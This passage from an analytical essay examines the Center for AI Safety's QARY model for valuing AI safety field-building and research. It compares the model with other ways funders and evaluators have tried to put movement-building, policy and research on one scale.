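The count also covers only organizations that McAleese could identify as working on AI safety. One commenter said that the Center for Human-Compatible AI has about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed in the table, and that many Chinese groups are missing. Such undercounting changes the growth rate only if the missing part of the field has grown faster or slower than the rest.

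More basically, growth alone doesn't show that early researchers cause it. If each new researcher attracts others, then adding one today makes the field larger for years, as CAIS supposes. If people join mainly because AI keeps getting more powerful and donors offer more money, an extra researcher in 2023 would have had much less effect on the size of the field in 2025. An early researcher's work might still be more valuable because fewer people are in the field, but that depends on how quickly the good problems run out. McAleese's figures don't show which explanation is right, and CAIS assumes the first in its interpretability example.

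### Replacing guesses with measurements

CAIS defended the framework more than the values in it. Zhang wrote that the posts were meant to offer a helpful way of thinking about these programs, not confident conclusions, and that better methods might well produce values inconsistent with the current ones. The code accepts other values, and *Parameters* suggests keeping separate sets for people with different views, so that anyone can run the model on their own assumptions alongside CAIS's.

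This defense is fair, but it works only if people understand what they would be replacing. The EA Forum reader understood the code well enough to run it and submit improvements to its documentation, but still had to guess what the most important number in the social's score meant.

For future estimates, Zhang wanted to survey participants before and after a program instead of relying on practitioners' intuitions. The Center for AI Safety also proposed comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. Some people who come to a safety social are already moving toward safety research, especially in a field that grows by a fifth or more each year, and without a control group they would all be counted as effects of the social.

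Whether such a study could detect the social's effect depends on which reading of the code is right. If about a hundred attendees each shift their research a little, a careful study of one event might detect those shifts. If one social in five converts one person, CAIS would have to follow about 15,000 attendees at 50 socials to expect ten conversions, then distinguish those ten from everyone who changed topic for some other reason.

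## Can movement-building and research share one scale?

Funders compare movement-building with research even without a common unit. A donor who funds a $350,000 student group and turns down a scientist has judged that the group will do more good with the money. Expressing such judgments in QARYs makes them explicit enough for others to dispute.

Much larger sums depend on unwritten judgments. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal writes that the foundation's capacity-building team, which pays for much of what CAIS calls field-building, gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal once split time between that team and technical research grants, then chose capacity-building partly because it seemed several times as impactful, maybe ten times. That estimate puts movement-building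 and research on one scale, but a reader can't tell which inputs it depends on.

An exchange rate is easier to dispute when it is written down. Alexander (2024, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*) asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment to value different goods in one unit, an extra technical researcher graduating from a training program like MATS. In the median of the 50 usable responses, one such researcher was worth as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. Improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth $8.1 million, or about 65 researchers.

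One commenter called these results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy," because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another answered that influential think tanks ask for only $2–5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. Others thought the five points needed a better definition. Commenters could have this argument only because the respondents gave figures instead of just recommending grants.

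### A student who goes into policy

The Center for AI Safety's scale, the QARY, assigns no value to policy work. The center concedes that labor from politicians, lobbyists and military leaders is "implicitly not valued," and considers the narrow focus on research the QARY's most important limitation. The limitation affects even programs meant to produce researchers, because some of their participants will choose other careers.

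Suppose an undergraduate joins a student group and takes a job in AI policy two years later. Without the group, the same student would have finished a PhD and worked on adversarial robustness. CAIS counts an average PhD graduate as 0.67 of a scientist, and a career that starts in eight years is worth about 0.75 present-day years. Leaving out the PhD itself, productivity and attrition, the lost research career was worth:

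0.67 × 1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5 QARYs

The policy career is worth 0 in the model, so the group scores −0.5 for this student, a worse result than if it had never met them.

CAIS's first remedy is a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, and Alexander's survey can supply one. On its medians, 93 typical policy people are worth the same 65 researchers, or 0.7 researchers each. So are just 4⅓ extraordinary policy people, at 15 researchers each. If a technical researcher is a scientist working on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and a career starting in two years is worth 2.9 present-day years, the group's score for this one student becomes:

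| Value of the policy career | QARYs credited to the group |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, as in CAIS's model | −0.5 |
| A typical policy person (0.7 × 10 × 2.9) | about 20 |
| An extraordinary policy person (15 × 10 × 2.9) | about 435 |

CAIS's published estimate of the whole student group's benefit is 50 QARYs. An exchange rate between movement-building and research removes the absurd zero, but one student's career can then be worth more than everything else the group does.

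The calculation also applies CAIS's 20% discount rate to policy, which is hard to defend. Legislation doesn't grow exponentially like a young research field, and a policy career might matter most in the one year when a bill comes up.

Policy work varies in quality too. One commenter on the survey would value the junior policy researcher it described at less than half the median rate, but someone who really knows how government works at more than ten times as much as that researcher. Policy would need its own weights for ability and relevance, which amounts to a second model.

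The other remedy is to estimate what both kinds of work do to existential risk. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried this for GovAI, a research center on the governance of AI. Sempere assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder. GovAI was supposed to raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Sempere's answer was a risk reduction of 0.081%, but the inputs give twice that:

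0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16%

The published figure appears to multiply by the initial 50% a second time. When Sempere replaced the single numbers with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52%. The estimate depends most on the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mainly on one person from GovAI holding a senior post at DeepMind.

An undergraduate's calculator, published in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), does something similar for research. It assumes that every doubling of total safety research cuts AI risk by 5%, though the author says nobody has measured this. The author also entered a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and credited it to a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%. Because the value of safety research rises in proportion to the risk, correcting this figure would raise the result about 33-fold. Such an error cancels out when a funder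 compares two research programs, but not when the funder compares a research program with a policy program whose value was estimated separately.

This second remedy is better in principle because it justifies the exchange rate instead of just setting it. So far, though, the justifications are so weak that a funder could derive almost any rate from them.

### Changing prices and shared credit

Fixed rates are a problem even among researchers. CAIS always counts an engineer's hour as a tenth of a scientist's, but a lab with ten scientists and no engineers might trade a scientist for an engineer. Alexander's respondents valued a typical AI journalist at 1.2 technical researchers, and a commenter wondered whether that was because there were so few AI journalists. Rates like these make sense for small changes to today's mix of people, but field-building is supposed to make larger ones.

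Adding up the benefits of several programs causes a different problem, because the same career can be counted more than once. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal about meeting people in AI safety at Harvard and then going to a retreat. Someone there offered Nadeau a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp, which led to an internship and later to the grantmaking job. If the Harvard contacts, the retreat and the bootcamp were all necessary for a career worth V, removing any one of them would lose V. Each therefore has a counterfactual benefit of V, and adding the three gives 3V for a single career.

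CAIS's definition of benefit has this property. It works for a funder considering cutting one program while the others continue, but a funder who cuts two would expect to lose 2V and actually lose V. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids the double counting by averaging the value each contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could join. Here it gives each program V/3. Sempere considered it for the grant experiment but asked for counterfactual values instead, because "estimating the Shapley value is a headache."

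Programs share the cost of producing a researcher as well as the credit. Alexander rounded the value of a researcher to $100,000, and a commenter involved in MATS replied that adding one participant costs only a fourth or a fifth of that. Another commenter pointed out that this low figure excludes the cost of earlier preparation, since most participants arrive after dozens or hundreds of hours of reading or long contact with other groups.

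### Whose view of relevance?

CAIS says its weights reflect its own worldview. Other people could enter their own weights, provided they have reasonably stable views about what research is worth. Sempere tested this in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022) by asking six researchers to compare the value of 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They mostly agreed on the order but disagreed widely about how much the documents differed in value. One researcher's values spanned a factor of about 100,000 from the least to the most valuable document, while another's spanned several trillion.

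They also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly.

Sempere's later experiment is closer to CAIS's problem, because the grants included a policy seminar series, fellowships and technical research. Evaluators rated each grant by two methods, and the same person's two 90% ranges often didn't overlap. After an hour of discussion the group mostly agreed. Sempere took this as only weak evidence of accuracy, since the evaluators may have either learned from or followed one another. These were quick exercises, and more time would probably have helped. But the researchers were valuing work that already existed, whereas CAIS's practitioners had to guess what people would work on.

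A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and most of it through helping others understand the situation or building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. Someone who believes this can't fix the QARY by changing its weights, such as the relevance of trojans research, because the unit leaves out most of what they care about.

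Other commenters worried that field-building does harm by supplying talent to companies that are making AI more powerful. Someone from MATS replied that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs eight to one. If each capabilities researcher does c times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the program does more good than harm as long as c is below 8. The MATS commenter thought c was closer to 0.01. CAIS's examples all use relevances of zero or more, so the worst they can assign to a person who moves into harmful work is zero benefit.

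### Counting researchers, careers and minutes

A simpler approach is to count the people who change careers. Arb Research, a consultancy, did this for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on a research project in a mentored team. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment and Arb's directors were camp alumni, although Sam Holton investigated independently.

Holton looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 had published work on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. Holton removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

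Holton settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Looking up publications is clearly better than asking organizers for their intuitions. But without a control group, Holton couldn't tell how many of the eight would have entered the field anyway, and had no measure of how good their research was.

After a commenter mentioned CAIS's model, Holton converted the camp's result to QARYs. If each new researcher produces 10 QARYs and costs $30,000, the camp scores 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton called this similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, but it is about 17 times the final MLSS figure of 19. The assessment also hadn't tested the assumption that each researcher produces 10 QARYs.

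A reply pointed out that at CAIS's discount rate even an endless career is worth no more than 5 present-day years, and that engineers count for much less than scientists. Holton then reduced ten years of work to 4.5 and counted only half of the new researchers:

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

A three-year wait before they start would halve this again, to about 38. That is only twice the MLSS score, so the two programs look fairly similar. But Holton did not apply CAIS's relevance weights, which would raise the 38 to 380 if all the new researchers worked on trojans.

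80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, used a unit that could include policy work. It counted a "significant plan change" when someone changed their plans because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. In 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 and added up the ratings. They had chosen to focus that year on changes rated 10, which rose from 19 to 50 while smaller changes declined. By the following year, they were aiming for changes rated 100. Donors and researchers typically valued moving someone into one of the target positions one to three years sooner at over $1 million in donations, according to *[Link] 80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*.

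80,000 Hours replaced this unit in 2019 and later chose not to rely on any single metric. Even the best replacement took hundreds of hours to compile, and raters often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings.

A recent attempt at a shared scale starts with videos because their audiences are easy to measure. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and their own agreement with that message, then divided by cost. Good channels produced about 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Unlike the QARY, this unit weights politicians heavily. An audience of only the US president could count as much as a billion average viewers. The unit also allows for harm, since a message can score as low as −1.

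Abramovitch and Chen scored one creator, Michaël Trazzi, at 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi corrected the viewing figures, counted $8,000 in costs instead of $24,000, and got 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included the value of Trazzi's unpaid time. The twentyfold disagreement came from minutes and dollars, the parts of the formula that people can measure. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the goal is for viewers to act.

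Abramovitch and Chen ultimately wanted to compare field-building, policy and research. But in April 2026, Chen said that Manifund, the funding platform where he works, was not preparing any more estimates.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, measures welfare instead. Its 2023 model compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Someone could compare a policy campaign with a research lab on this scale, but would first have to estimate how much each reduces risk, which CAIS wanted to avoid.

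The model draws 150,000 samples from the ranges its users enter, and it allows for projects that backfire. When it includes the very long-term future, 150,000 samples are too few to show whether an existential risk project does good on average. The estimated average switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and becomes stable only after billions of samples. Estimates in a unit broad enough to cover everything may therefore be too unstable to help someone choose between two AI safety programs.

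### How funders decide

Coefficient Giving relies partly on asking people what influenced them. Of the 329 people it surveyed in 2023, 60% named a program or organization funded by its capacity-building team as one of the four main influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, at 25%. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* appears to use the same survey to support its case for this work, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

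The survey is good evidence that these programs influence people who end up in the field. It can't give a cost per researcher, because it leaves out participants who went on to do something else. Bergal warns that the sample came partly from capacity-building organizations, and that respondents knew who was asking. She also says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work.

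In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone publishes AI safety comparisons like those of GiveWell, the global health charity evaluator. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, replied that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Several answers explained why such comparisons are rare. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who used to work at GiveWell, said that AI safety changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date. For example, an organization that works with one political party could lose much of its value after an election. Chen added that large funders have little incentive to publish and that criticism is awkward in a small field.

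These are good reasons to distrust a precise public ranking, but weaker reasons to leave the judgments unwritten, especially when so few people make them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested the sensible compromise of stating a worldview and then estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve if that worldview is right. CAIS's separate parameter sets would allow this.

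### What people did with CAIS's numbers

CAIS said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate programs for students and professionals. That year, a donor platform called GiveWiki asked evaluators to rate the output of AI safety projects against that of a video about AI takeover. *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (Drescher, 2023) reports that one evaluator rated the output of the NeurIPS ML Safety Social at about 300 times that of the video. The evaluator based this on a "modeling effort" that was almost certainly by CAIS, whose models score the same event.

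If the evaluator accepted the estimate of 150 QARYs for the social, the video was worth half a research year. The evaluator made this comparison, not CAIS, which didn't score any videos. The comparison also relied on the social's weakest input, a single line of code that accounted for 97% of the social's effect on relevance.

GiveWiki dropped these ratings from its ranking because only two outputs had more than two evaluations. Instead, it had evaluators divide credits among whole projects, and the project that included the social ranked second of 21. GiveWiki still left that project off its list of top recommendations because it had too little data on the project's donors.

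### When AI does the research

CAIS defines a research year by the hours a person works. We infer that hours worked will become a poor measure of research as AI agents do more of it. Two equally able scientists could each work 2,000 hours, but one who directs a large team of agents might get far more done. CAIS could assign that scientist a higher productivity, but the QARY would then partly measure access to computing power, which the field-building program didn't pay for. Human time may keep its value longer on problems where success is hard to measure.

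Student programs would lose more of their value if AI systems overtook human researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If human research stopped adding anything five years after a program, then at CAIS's discount rate, a career that starts immediately would lose a third of its value and one that starts in two years would lose half. A student who needs eight years to finish a PhD would contribute nothing after graduating. Another commenter replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. If so, programs that get students into research quickly would keep more than half of their value.
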